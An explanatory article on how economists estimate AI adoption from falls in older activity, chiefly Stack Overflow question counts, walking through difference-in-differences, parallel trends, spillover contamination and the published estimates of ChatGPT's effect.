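# Measuring AI adoption from the activity it replaces: Q&amp;A sites, search volume and freelance markets

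## How a fall in activity can indicate AI use

People who start using an AI tool often do less of something else, such as posting questions on forums, searching the web or hiring freelance writers. The companies that run these tools keep most of their usage records private, so some economists and computer scientists estimate AI use from falls in the older activities. A fall interpreted as a sign that people are using AI instead is called a *substitution trace*.

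Before November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, a programmer who got an unfamiliar error message might have searched the web, found no answer, and posted a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Today she can paste the error into a chatbot and get a fix that works. An outsider can't see that exchange, only the number of questions on Stack Overflow, which is one lower than it would have been. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, looked for many such missing questions in the site's weekly totals.

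An analyst can count the questions people posted but not the ones they didn't. The analyst therefore estimates what the total would have been had the AI tools not appeared (the *counterfactual*) and treats the difference from the actual total as the effect of AI. That estimate is the hardest part, because the total also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Something other than AI that changes the same measure at the same time is a *confounder*.

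### Adoption, intensity, substitution and impact

"How much are people using AI?" can mean several things, and the answers can differ enormously.

*Adoption* is the share of people or firms that use AI at all in a stated period. For example, Young (2026) reports in *Adoption Telemetry* that Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts as active anyone who has taken one intentional action with it in the past 28 days. *Intensity of use* is how often, or for what share of their tasks, adopters use AI. Young, a consultant, complains that an employee who tries an assistant twice a week and an employee whose whole job has changed around it look identical on such a dashboard. Young cites figures from ActivTrak, which sells workplace-monitoring software, showing that 57% of AI users spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools. In a separate ActivTrak series covering more than 120,000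 workers, only about 2% of users had made AI a consistent part of their workflow. ActivTrak's customers are not a random sample of employers, and hours in a tool are a rough guide to its importance, because a fix that takes thirty seconds to get can save an afternoon. Still, an adoption figure alone would not show how widely use varies among adopters.

*Substitution* is using AI for a task that one would otherwise have done another way. Our programmer's use of the chatbot was substitution. If she had asked it to write extra tests that she would never have written herself, she would have used AI just as much without substituting it for anything.

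*Economic impact* is the effect of AI use on output, costs, wages and prices, which a count of questions doesn't measure. The chatbot's fix may have saved her an hour, or it may break next week. The volunteer who would have answered her on Stack Overflow saves some time, but the next person with the same error finds no public answer, which is the loss that most worries del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

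A fall in activity is most directly evidence of substitution, and estimating adoption from it takes further information. Suppose half of all programming questions have gone to chatbots. The number of missing questions would be the same whether every programmer took half of their questions to a chatbot, which is 100% adoption, or half of the programmers took all of theirs, which is 50%.

### What goes into a question count

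The number of questions on a site is the product of five things:

**questions counted = problems arising × share needing outside help × (1 − share taken to AI) × share of the remainder brought to this site × share that stays published**

This holds by definition, so people can disagree only about the sizes of the factors. The last factor is needed because sites delete some posts, which are then missing from archives downloaded later.

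In a hypothetical month before chatbots, programmers run into 25,000 problems and need outside help with a fifth of them, or 5,000. They post a quarter of those as questions on a particular site, and 80% of the resulting 1,250 questions remain on the site, so the analyst counts 1,000. The table shows that month and three possible later ones.

| | Problems arising | Need outside help | Taken to AI | Remainder brought to this site | Stay published | Questions counted |
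|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 25,000 | 20% | 0% | 25% | 80% | 1,000 |
| AI takes three quarters | 25,000 | 20% | 75% | 25% | 80% | 250 |
| AI takes half, rivals take half of the rest | 25,000 | 20% | 50% | 12.5% | 80% | 250 |
| AI takes three quarters, problems double | 50,000 | 20% | 75% | 25% | 80% | 500 |

If nothing else changed, a fall from 1,000 questions to 250 means that three quarters of them went to AI. But the count would also fall to 250 if only half went to AI and the site lost half of the remainder to rival forums. And if programmers were writing twice as much software and meeting twice as many problems, AI could take three quarters of their questions while the count fell by only 50%.

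Let *R* be the later count as a fraction of the earlier one, and let *k* be the combined change in the four factors other than AI. If nobody used AI at the start, the share taken to AI is 1 − *R*/*k*. For a fall of 75%, *R* is 0.25. The AI share is then 75% if *k* is 1, 87.5% if *k* is 2, and zero if *k* is 0.25, because the other factors account for the whole fall. The same fall is therefore compatible with anything from no AI use to nearly complete substitution, depending on the analyst's estimate of *k*.

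Large falls are more informative than small ones. Suppose an analyst is confident that the other factors together lowered the count by at most a fifth or raised it by at most a quarter (*k* between 0.8 and 1.25). A fall of 75% then implies an AI share between about 69% and 80%, while a fall of 10% implies a share anywhere between zero and 28%.

In practice AI also changes the other factors, which makes *k* harder to pin down:

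- AI creates problems as well as solving them. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that the share of Stack Overflow questions carrying the tag for OpenAI's programming interface rose almost 19-fold after ChatGPT's release, though only from 0.008% to 0.150%.
- An assistant built into a code editor can prevent an error before the programmer notices it. That is AI use, but it lowers the number of problems and leaves the share taken to a chatbot alone.
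- Once some questions have gone, others may follow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that experienced users gain less visibility from answering when fewer developers are on the site. If answers then get slower, people take their questions to other forums, and part of the fall is a consequence of AI use without being AI use.

The share of questions taken to AI is also an average over very different questions. Han and colleagues had an AI model grade a sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. A site that accepted only advanced questions would presumably have shown a much smaller fall in activity, even if the same programmers used the same chatbots.

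### Uses that leave no trace, and why analysts want traces anyway

Much AI use replaces nothing that anyone recorded. A programmer who asks a chatbot might otherwise have asked a colleague, read the manual or given up. A manager who has a chatbot polish an email would not have hired an editor. No count falls in any of these cases. There could therefore be a great deal of AI use even if every available measure showed no fall, as long as that use replaced private effort or added to it.

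The uses that do leave traces need not be typical either. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, studied four million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which the company had matched to the US Department of Labor's list of work tasks. Just 5% of the tasks accounted for 59% of the conversations. Generalising from a trace of one of those heavily used tasks to work as a whole would badly overstate AI use, while generalising from one of the other tasks would understate it.

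Analysts still want to use traces because the alternatives also have gaps. As Agarwal and colleagues note, most studies of AI adoption rely on indirect measures such as patents, company surveys and the skills named in job advertisements, which do not capture the use of AI on particular tasks. Question counts have several advantages. Every post is dated, so analysts can track the count weekly. The data costs almost nothing, since anyone can download the archive of Stack Overflow and its sister sites. It records what people did, so it doesn't depend on self-reports as a survey does. Because Stack Overflow has run since 2008, it also provides a fourteen-year baseline from before ChatGPT, which a survey that first asked about chatbots in 2023 lacks.

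Researchers need that history to estimate what activity would have been without AI. The crudest method is to extend the old trend and measure how far activity falls below it. Most researchers prefer to use a second data series as well.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a programming site receives 1,000 questions a week before ChatGPT's release and 600 a week afterwards. A second site, on a subject that chatbots handle badly, falls from 500 to 450.

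| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming site | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| Comparison site | 500 | 450 | −50 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −350 |

The second site's loss of 50 questions a week serves as an estimate of the general decline in question-and-answer sites. Subtracting it from the programming site's loss leaves 350 questions a week as the estimated effect of AI. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in a less affected comparison group from the change in the affected group. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental method, meaning one that estimates causal effects without an experiment.

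The estimate depends on whether the comparison site's loss is treated as a number of questions or as a percentage. That site lost 50 questions, or 10% of its total. If the programming site would also have lost 50 questions without AI, the counterfactual is 950 and the fall due to AI is 37%. If it would have lost 10%, or 100 questions, the counterfactual is 900 and AI accounts for 300 questions, a fall of 33%. Baker and colleagues warn that the assumption behind the method can hold for a quantity and fail for its logarithm, or the reverse. Proportions make more sense for websites of very different sizes, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used the logarithm of weekly posts, allowing for each site's usual level and for any shock that affected all the sites in the same week.

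Weighting can matter even more. Baker and colleagues give the example of the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They compared death rates in counties that expanded it with rates in counties that did not. When they counted every county equally, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.1 deaths per 100,000 adults. When they weighted counties by population, it was a decrease of 2.6. The first figure is an estimate for the average county and the second for the average adult. Researchers who pool data from many forums similarly have to choose between estimating the effect for the average forum and for the average post.

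### Parallel trends

The subtraction is valid only if activity in the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI, which is called the *parallel trends* assumption. The sites can otherwise differ, including in size.

In the example, the programming site might have been heading for a 20% fall even without AI, perhaps because its moderators had become stricter. Its true counterfactual would then be 800 questions, and AI would account for 200 of the lost questions, not the 300 in the proportional estimate. All four observed numbers would be the same, so the analyst could not detect the error from the table. This is why Baker and colleagues call the assumption "fundamentally untestable".

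Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before ChatGPT was released. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used 48 weeks of data from before the release. They estimated the gap between Stack Overflow and its comparison sites separately for each week, to see whether it was already widening, and in another version they let each site follow its own trend. Such checks are useful but not conclusive. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain that the tests often have low statistical power, so they can miss a real divergence, and that publishing only the comparisons that pass introduces bias. Two sites can also move together for years and then diverge in the month ChatGPT appears for some other reason. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, give the example of a rival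 community that emerges at the same time, which would draw questions away from Stack Overflow without affecting the earlier trends.

A comparison site helps with *k*. If the number of problems, the need for help, the pull of rivals and the rate of deletion all changed in the same proportion at both sites, these changes cancel when the analyst divides one site's change by the other's, but a change at only one site does not.

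### When AI reaches the comparison group

Even after *k* is eliminated, the comparison site's own losses to AI can still bias the estimate. The analyst recovers the share of questions that did not go to AI at the programming site, divided by the same share at the comparison site. If the comparison site lost nothing to AI, the example gives the right answer, an AI share of one third. If AI caused the comparison site's 10% fall, the true share at the programming site is 40% and the estimate is too low. If both sites lost half of their questions to AI, the estimated effect is zero.

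Economists call this a spillover problem, and it arises whenever a treatment also affects the comparison group. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) analyses it for neighbouring places: if nearby comparison areas also benefit from a policy, they no longer show what would have happened without it, and the analyst underestimates the effect. Spillovers can also make the estimate too large. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) describes Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks, after which purchases fell in the city and rose in neighbouring areas, probably because people shopped across the boundary. Using those areas as the comparison would have counted the displaced purchases twice, as a loss in the city and as growth next door. The same problem arises with websites when users move from the forum being studied to the one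 used as its comparison. If 40 of the comparison site's 450 questions had come over from the programming site, the shared decline would be 18% rather than 10%, and the estimated effect of AI would be too large.

There is some evidence that AI also reached the obvious comparison sites for Stack Overflow, the other sites in the Stack Exchange network, which cover subjects from parenting to blockchains. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 of these sites. From the second quarter of 2023, the words appeared about 14% more often than their earlier trend predicted. Among 1,000 lists of ordinary words of similar frequency, the largest rise was about 7%. Relative to matched words, the increase was about 29% on the third of sites where users edited answers least,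 and there was no increase on the third where they edited most. Liu could not observe anyone using a chatbot, and the study covers answers, so it does not measure how many questions the sites lost. But its results make it hard to assume that AI left a site in the network untouched merely because the site was not about programming.

A good comparison site must be one that AI could not have affected, but it must also resemble the affected site. These requirements conflict because the sites most like Stack Overflow are the ones whose questions a chatbot can also answer. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the general trade-off between excluding every unit that might be affected, which leaves few comparable ones, and excluding too few, which leaves a bias.

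Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with sites where ChatGPT was less useful or harder to access. They chose two mathematics sites because the free version of ChatGPT at the time scored no higher than the 20th percentile on advanced high-school mathematics exams. They also chose the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. People there could still use it through a virtual private network, so the researchers expected some contamination and called their estimate a lower bound. Contamination would make the estimate too low, but the true effect is not necessarily larger, because a confounder that reduced activity only on Stack Overflow would push the estimate up.

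The comparison was also usable only for a limited time. When the researchers extended their data to the spring of 2024, they counted Stack Overflow's posts but did not rerun the difference-in-differences analysis, because they considered the four sites "no longer valid counterfactuals". Capable models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics.

Burtch and colleagues built counterfactuals in other ways. For visits to Stack Overflow, they used a *synthetic control*, a mix of other popular websites weighted so that its traffic matched Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT's release. This can suffer from the same contamination if ChatGPT changed traffic to the sites in the mix. For questions, they compared the number posted in 50 popular topics with the number in the same topics and months a year earlier. ChatGPT did not exist in the winter of 2021–22, so it cannot have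 contaminated that baseline. But the estimated effect of AI also includes the effect of anything else new in the winter of 2022–23 that changed how many questions programmers posted.

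## How much of Stack Overflow's decline AI caused

Programmers posted 969 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from about 207,000 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. The counts below come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database, as reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German technology site.

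| Month | New questions | Change since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 | |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −84% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −96% |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | −98% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −99% |

The latest counts vary with the date of the query. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reported 1,076 questions for June 2026 from an August query, while KIberblick reported 1,705 from an October query. The difference of 629 questions hardly matters compared with the loss of 108,000.

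The monthly count fell by about 98,000 between its peak in March 2014 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 108,000 after that. ChatGPT can therefore account for at most about 52% of the whole decline. Its share of the loss since November 2022 is harder to estimate, and researchers have done so only for the first few months.

### The comparison with four other sites

The best-known estimate is by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared Stack Overflow with four other sites. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were Mathematics, which takes university-level questions, and MathOverflow, which takes research-level ones. The researchers used posts from January 2022 to May 2023, including 25 weeks after ChatGPT's release. Starting in 2022 excluded the surge in posting during the pandemic and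 the return to normal that followed.

They then fitted this equation:

**log(posts on site *p* in week *t*) = α*ₚ* + λ*ₜ* + β × treated*ₚₜ* + ε*ₚₜ***

The term α*ₚ* is each site's usual level of activity, so it doesn't matter that Stack Overflow is far bigger than the others. The term λ*ₜ* covers whatever raised or lowered posting on all five sites in the same week, such as Christmas. "Treated" equals one for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release onwards and zero otherwise, and ε*ₚₜ* is what the equation doesn't explain. β is therefore the average gap that opened between Stack Overflow and the other sites after the release.

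The researchers estimated β at −0.163. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means Stack Overflow received 15% fewer posts (1 − e^−0.163) than it would have if its activity had changed in proportion to that of the other four sites.

This is an average over six months in which more and more people were trying ChatGPT. To see how the effect developed, the researchers also estimated a separate β for each week, measured against the week before the release. The gap began to widen steadily about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. Over the same six months, the raw number of posts fell by a third, from about 60,000 a week to 40,000. By this method's estimate, ChatGPT caused most, but not all, of the raw fall.

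Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound mainly because their comparison sites were contaminated. They add that some users may have posted text written by ChatGPT on Stack Overflow, which would have raised the count, although the site banned such posts within a week of ChatGPT's release. They also point out that weekly posts kept falling, to about 30,000 by May 2024. The first two reasons would make 25% too low for April 2023. The continued fall doesn't show that the estimate was too low, because it happened later.

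### How firm the 15% is

The headline figures count answers as well as questions, but using a chatbot replaces posting a question. Answers fall partly because there are fewer questions to answer and partly because volunteers lose interest. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted only questions, the estimated fall shrank to 10%, which is the figure closest to the share of questions that people took to AI.

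It is also much less certain. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 20% fall to a 1% rise. For questions and answers together, the interval is a fall of between about 5% and 24%.

An earlier version of the work, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), gives some idea of how much the choice of method matters. It found a 16% fall in posts using data that started in 2019, a separate long-term trend for each site and a slightly different transformation of the counts. The estimate for questions alone was again significant only at the 10% level.

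Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression has 370 observations but only one affected site. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites leaves in the estimate anything that happened only to Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues *clustered* their errors by month, which doesn't solve this. It allows for events that disturbed several sites in the same month but treats each month as independent of the next. A site that does slightly worse than expected in January will probably do so again in February, in which case 25 weeks of data contain much less information than they seem to. The usual remedy is to cluster by site, which works with the 151 Reddit communities that Ibrahim and Zaki studied but not with five sites of which only one is affected.

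Ibrahim and Zaki measured how misleading such drift can be. They compared Reddit communities for practical advice with communities for hobbies such as knitting, then repeated the analysis for 66 pretend launch dates before ChatGPT existed. Although the true effect on those dates was zero, the estimates for the advice communities ranged from about a 12% fall to a 10% rise. For communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, the estimate at ChatGPT's real release was an 18% fall (*p* = 0.002), but the average estimate for the pretend dates was also an 18% fall.

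These tests measured drift between groups of Reddit communities, so they don't show how far Stack Overflow was drifting from the two mathematics sites and two foreign-language sites. They do make an effect of 10% or 15% look less certain than its standard error suggests. The weekly estimates are somewhat reassuring, because slow drift should also have been visible before the release, and Stack Overflow moved much like the other sites until then.

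### The check on individual programmers

If ChatGPT caused the fall, people who use it should post less. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested this with Stack Overflow's 2023 developer survey, which 89,184 people answered that May. They compared regular ChatGPT users with non-users who resembled them in age, country, education, experience, job and programming language. The ChatGPT users were less likely to post at least once a week, but only by 0.8 percentage points, or 2.7% in relative terms.

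That seems far too small to explain a 15% fall in posts, even if every programmer had adopted ChatGPT. The researchers' explanation is that the survey missed the programmers who had stopped visiting Stack Overflow because of ChatGPT. The site recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so those programmers were unlikely to see the invitation. The people who did respond were engaged users, of whom about 75% had posted on the site at some time and 42% visited it daily.

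This is plausible, and the measure is also crude, since someone who went from ten posts a week to one would still count as a weekly contributor. But there could also be a bias in the other direction. Programmers who were already tired of Stack Overflow may have been quicker to try ChatGPT, in which case even the 0.8 points would partly reflect their earlier habits. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether anyone posted less after adopting ChatGPT. The survey result matches the main estimate in direction but gives very little support for its size.

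### Other estimates for the same months

Burtch and colleagues studied almost the same period with different counterfactuals. They found that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%, relative to a synthetic control drawn from the 1,000 most popular websites. In a column for Communications of the ACM, they reported that by late March 2023 questions per topic were down more than 10% compared with a year earlier. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite this research as using the synthetic control to find a fall of roughly 20% in posting, but Burtch and colleagues applied that method to visits in the published paper.

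Burtch and colleagues compared the change from autumn to winter in one year with the same change in the year before. Ibrahim and Zaki object that a comparison with the previous year leaves long-running trends in the estimate. This is only partly right here, because a steady rate of decline would appear in both years and cancel out, but the effect of a decline that was already speeding up in 2022 would remain in the estimate.

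Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* that the number of questions fell by 14% on average and by 28% by May 2023. Ibrahim and Zaki report that the study compared one part of Stack Overflow with another, and that a 2023 conference version put the fall at only 2.6%. The fivefold difference between the two versions shows how much these figures depend on the study's design.

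| Study | Measure | Compared with | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions and answers | Four other sites | 15% on average, about 25% by late April 2023 |
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions only | Four other sites | 10% on average |
| Burtch and colleagues | Questions per topic | Same topics a year earlier | More than 10% by late March 2023 |
| Burtch and colleagues | Visits | Weighted mix of other websites | 12% |
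| Xue and colleagues | Questions | Other activity on Stack Overflow | 14% on average, 28% by May 2023 |

The agreement is still useful evidence because the designs have different weaknesses. An event that affected the whole of Stack Overflow in the winter of 2022–23 would distort a comparison with other sites or with the previous year, but would largely cancel out in a comparison within the site. Taken together, the three studies reasonably suggest a fall of 10% to 15% over the first six months, reaching perhaps a quarter by the end.

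Burtch and colleagues repeated their analysis for Reddit communities on the same programming topics and found no decline. They attribute the difference to Reddit's "social fabric", arguing that people go to Stack Overflow purely for information but to Reddit partly for company, which ChatGPT is less able to provide. The difference may have other causes. Some programmers may have moved from Stack Overflow to Reddit, which would hide any loss to AI on Reddit and exaggerate it on Stack Overflow. Reddit post counts also include news, jokes and arguments, which people do not take to a chatbot.

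Ibrahim and Zaki's results make it less likely that the Reddit finding is peculiar to programmers' forums. They studied 26 advice communities on subjects such as law, personal finance and technical support, where ChatGPT could answer questions directly. Over the first six months, posts there rose by 5.1% relative to hobby communities, and the 95% interval excluded any fall larger than 3.4%. They also ran AI-text detectors on a later sample, from 2024–25, and found that the share of machine-written posts had grown by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. So people kept asking for help on Reddit even on subjects where ChatGPT could answer, and an analyst who assumed that Stack Overflow's decline was typical would have badly overestimated substitution there.

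### Which questions disappeared

Differences between programming languages are some of the better evidence that AI was responsible, because a site-wide problem should affect every language. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted a separate trend for each of 69 languages, looking for a change of slope at ChatGPT's release. Most slopes turned downwards, with Python and JavaScript among the most affected. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running computations on graphics cards, increased slightly, though not significantly. CUDA is widely used for machine learning, so the AI boom probably created new questions about it.

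The falls tended to be larger for languages with more projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code (the correlation was −0.45), as one would expect if ChatGPT answered best where it had the most code to learn from. The size of the fall was not clearly related to the salaries of the programmers who use each language.

Part of the correlation may be an artefact of the units, however, because the researchers measured each language's fall in standard deviations of its own weekly count. Rarely used languages have noisy counts, so the same percentage fall is fewer standard deviations for them than for Python. A separate comparison of more and less popular languages did point the same way as the correlation.

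Burtch and colleagues found a similar pattern by topic. Questions about Python, CSS, SQL and the data library Pandas fell sharply, while those about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and Spring, a framework for large business systems, hardly fell. Getting help with a company server that won't start usually requires explaining how the company set it up, which a chatbot in early 2023 couldn't look up.

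If people asked ChatGPT the questions it could answer, those still posted on Stack Overflow should also be harder. Helic and Santos (*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, 2025) tested this at Graz University of Technology with about six million posts from the two years to May 2023, using the first year as the comparison. The average question grew from about 39 lines to 43.5 in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and the code in questions got longer too.

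Helic and Santos measured difficulty directly by training a classifier on 2,360 practice problems from LeetCode, a site for preparing for programming job interviews that labels each problem easy, medium or hard. They then applied it to the Stack Overflow questions. The estimated probability that a question was of medium difficulty rose by 4% of a standard deviation for Python, 7% for web development and 11% for Java, while the probability that it was easy fell. There was no consistent change for hard questions.

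These shifts are small, and the classifier may be less reliable than it looks. It scored almost perfectly on held-out LeetCode problems, but the data included each problem in four programming languages. Unless all four versions were kept together when the data was split, the classifier had been trained on many of the test problems in another language. LeetCode's interview puzzles are also a poor model for Stack Overflow questions such as why a login page has stopped working. Han and colleagues found a much larger shift towards advanced questions three years after the release. That is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the change Helic and Santos detected was an early stage of a long process.

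The novelty of questions changed as well as their difficulty. Knowledge at Wharton describes a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li in which posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release. Seven months later, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Many of them combined specialised subjects that people had not previously asked about together. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) reports that, after the release, the users it calls producers were the most likely to ask about new and rising topics. That study compared groups of users after the release, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT caused the difference.

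Researchers disagree about whether the remaining questions were also better. Xue and colleagues report that average quality rose substantially, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received. This disagreement matters less for estimating AI use than the shift in difficulty. As easy questions disappear, the rest are increasingly those a chatbot is least able to answer, so the count can keep falling only if AI becomes more capable or people leave the site for other reasons.

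### Who stopped posting

The early studies gave conflicting accounts of who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after the release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Xue and colleagues also found the strongest effects among inexperienced users. Dominik Gutt and Martin Quinn of the Rotterdam School of Management found that whether people switched to ChatGPT depended on how they had used forums, and Ibrahim and Zaki cite their estimate of an 18.2% fall for casual users.

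Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues got almost the opposite result. They grouped posts by how many the author had made before. First-time posters made only 8% fewer posts than expected from the comparison sites. The shortfall was about 22% among people with 1 to 10 earlier posts, about the same among those with 11 to 100, and 15% among those with more than 100.

Different definitions may explain much of this. A programmer who opened an account in 2015 and first posted in 2023 is an old user by account age but a new one by number of posts. Burtch and colleagues also looked only at people asking questions, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues included answers, which made up most of the fall among experienced and expert users. In addition, a newcomer who posts once and never returns still counts as a first-time poster, so the loss appears only in the group with 1 to 10 earlier posts. A small fall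 among first-time posters and a large one in the next group would be consistent with newcomers still arriving but no longer coming back.

A study of smaller sites supports that reading. Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University followed seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025 in *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation*, which they posted in August 2026. Stack Overflow was not one of them. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) gives the share of newcomers who were still active a year after arriving:

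| Sites | Before generative AI | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 47% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 26% |

The share of askers posting for the first time fell by similar amounts in all three groups. Retention of the most active users did not fall significantly in any of them. Du and colleagues conclude that AI had more effect on which users returned than on which users arrived.

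They also describe a gradient, with larger losses where a machine can more easily produce the answer and a user can more easily check it. The gradient holds in percentage points. In relative terms, cooking and travel lost about as many of their newcomers as physics and chemistry did, and only the two computing sites stand out. Two sites are weak evidence for a general rule, particularly when one of them is about artificial intelligence, a subject whose audience changed completely in those years.

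*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written posts, suggests that the number of first-time contributors fell after the ban. The ban came less than a week after ChatGPT's release, so weekly counts can barely separate the effects of the two.

High-reputation users also withdrew from Stack Overflow at an accelerating rate in 2022, according to an analysis by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland reported by InfrastructureNews (2026). TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* reports that Ching attributes this to "signal compression", meaning that experts gain less recognition for their answers when anyone can produce one that looks expert. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, which weakens this explanation, and counts of departures can't establish why people left. But if experts did leave for this reason, AI reduced activity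 on the site in a way that didn't depend on people asking chatbots their questions instead.

### After mid-2023

All the causal estimates for Stack Overflow end by May 2023, before most of the decline. According to PPC Land's figures, people posted 788,512 questions in 2023, or about 66,000 a month, 60% of the November 2022 level. The annual total fell to 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. In the first seven months of 2026, people posted 12,322.

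No study has estimated how much of this later fall AI caused, because the comparisons that worked in early 2023 no longer do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison when capable models reached Russia and China and improved at mathematics. Comparisons with the previous year fail from December 2023 onwards, because the previous year also comes after ChatGPT's release. An analyst could use 2021–22 as the baseline instead, but unrelated changes accumulate over a longer gap. Ibrahim and Zaki found that changes in posting varied more between Reddit communities as the two periods being compared grew further apart. A synthetic control requires popular websites whose traffic AI has not changed, which would be hard to find today. The estimates of 10% to 28% therefore cover ChatGPT's first six months and don't measure AI's effect now.

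The size of the fall does rule out some answers. Between November 2022 and September 2026, the number of questions fell to 0.9% of its earlier level. If causes other than AI would have halved the number, then about 98% of the questions that would otherwise have been asked on the site went to AI. If other causes would have removed nine tenths of the questions, the share would still be 91%.

That arithmetic treats the other causes as separate from AI, but on a dying site they are linked. If chatbots took 90% of the questions, the monthly count would fall from 109,000 to 10,900. Many of the people who used to answer would then leave, replies would slow down, and nine in ten of the remaining askers might try GitHub, Reddit or a colleague instead. That would leave about 1,090 questions, close to the actual figure. AI would have caused the entire fall, but 9% of the original questions would have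 gone to other people, and an analyst who assumed that every missing question went to a chatbot would put chatbots' share at 99%. Du and colleagues found that the typical wait for a first answer grew by two to five hours on the sites they studied, so the mechanism is realistic. Nobody has measured how many of Stack Overflow's missing questions it accounts for.

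## What else lowered the Stack Overflow count

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The causes of that earlier decline continued after the launch, and new ones appeared. Most of these causes made the later decline larger, so an analyst who ignores them attributes too much of it to AI, but a few made it smaller.

### The decline before ChatGPT

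Stack Overflow's busiest year was 2016, although people usually date its decline from March 2014, the busiest month. According to PPC Land, programmers posted 2.18 million questions in 2016 and more than two million in every year from 2013 to 2017. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, an essay by a former contributor who retrieved the totals for 216 months, dates the sustained decline to March 2018, when the count was 14.2% lower than a year earlier.

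The pandemic interrupted this decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) explains that programmers who suddenly had to work from home went online with questions they would have asked a colleague. hopeseekr's *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats* puts the monthly count at 182,361 in May 2020, 23% more than in May 2019. By November 2020, the count was 9% lower than a year earlier.

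This surge can bias an estimate of AI's effect in either direction. Measuring the fall from May 2020 overstates the effect, because it includes the return to normal. Extending the trend from 2020 to 2022 understates it, because the return to normal makes the projected decline too steep and the counterfactual too low. The table extends three trends from the November 2022 count, using PPC Land's annual totals.

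| Years used for the trend | Fall per year | Questions expected in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | 7% | 83,000 |
| 2019 to 2022 | 9% | 77,000 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 15% | 58,000 |

The actual count was 969, which is 98% lower than expected even under the steepest trend. Whatever caused the old decline can't explain the new one unless it became far stronger after 2022. Over ChatGPT's first six months, however, the same trends would have reduced the number of questions by 4% to 8%. That is large relative to the causal estimates of 10% to 15%, so a study that didn't adjust for the trend would badly overstate ChatGPT's effect.

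### Closed questions

Stack Overflow's experienced users can close a question they consider unclear, off-topic or a duplicate, after which nobody can post an answer. Many of them think the site depends on closing such questions. *Stack Overflow Culture* (Skeet, 2018) describes the site's goal as building a repository of high-quality questions and answers, which differs from the goal of someone who has to fix a program by a deadline. In *Bye Stack Overflow* (2026), a member of more than 15 years explains that they left after other users closed and deleted a question that a maintainer of the software knew how to answer.

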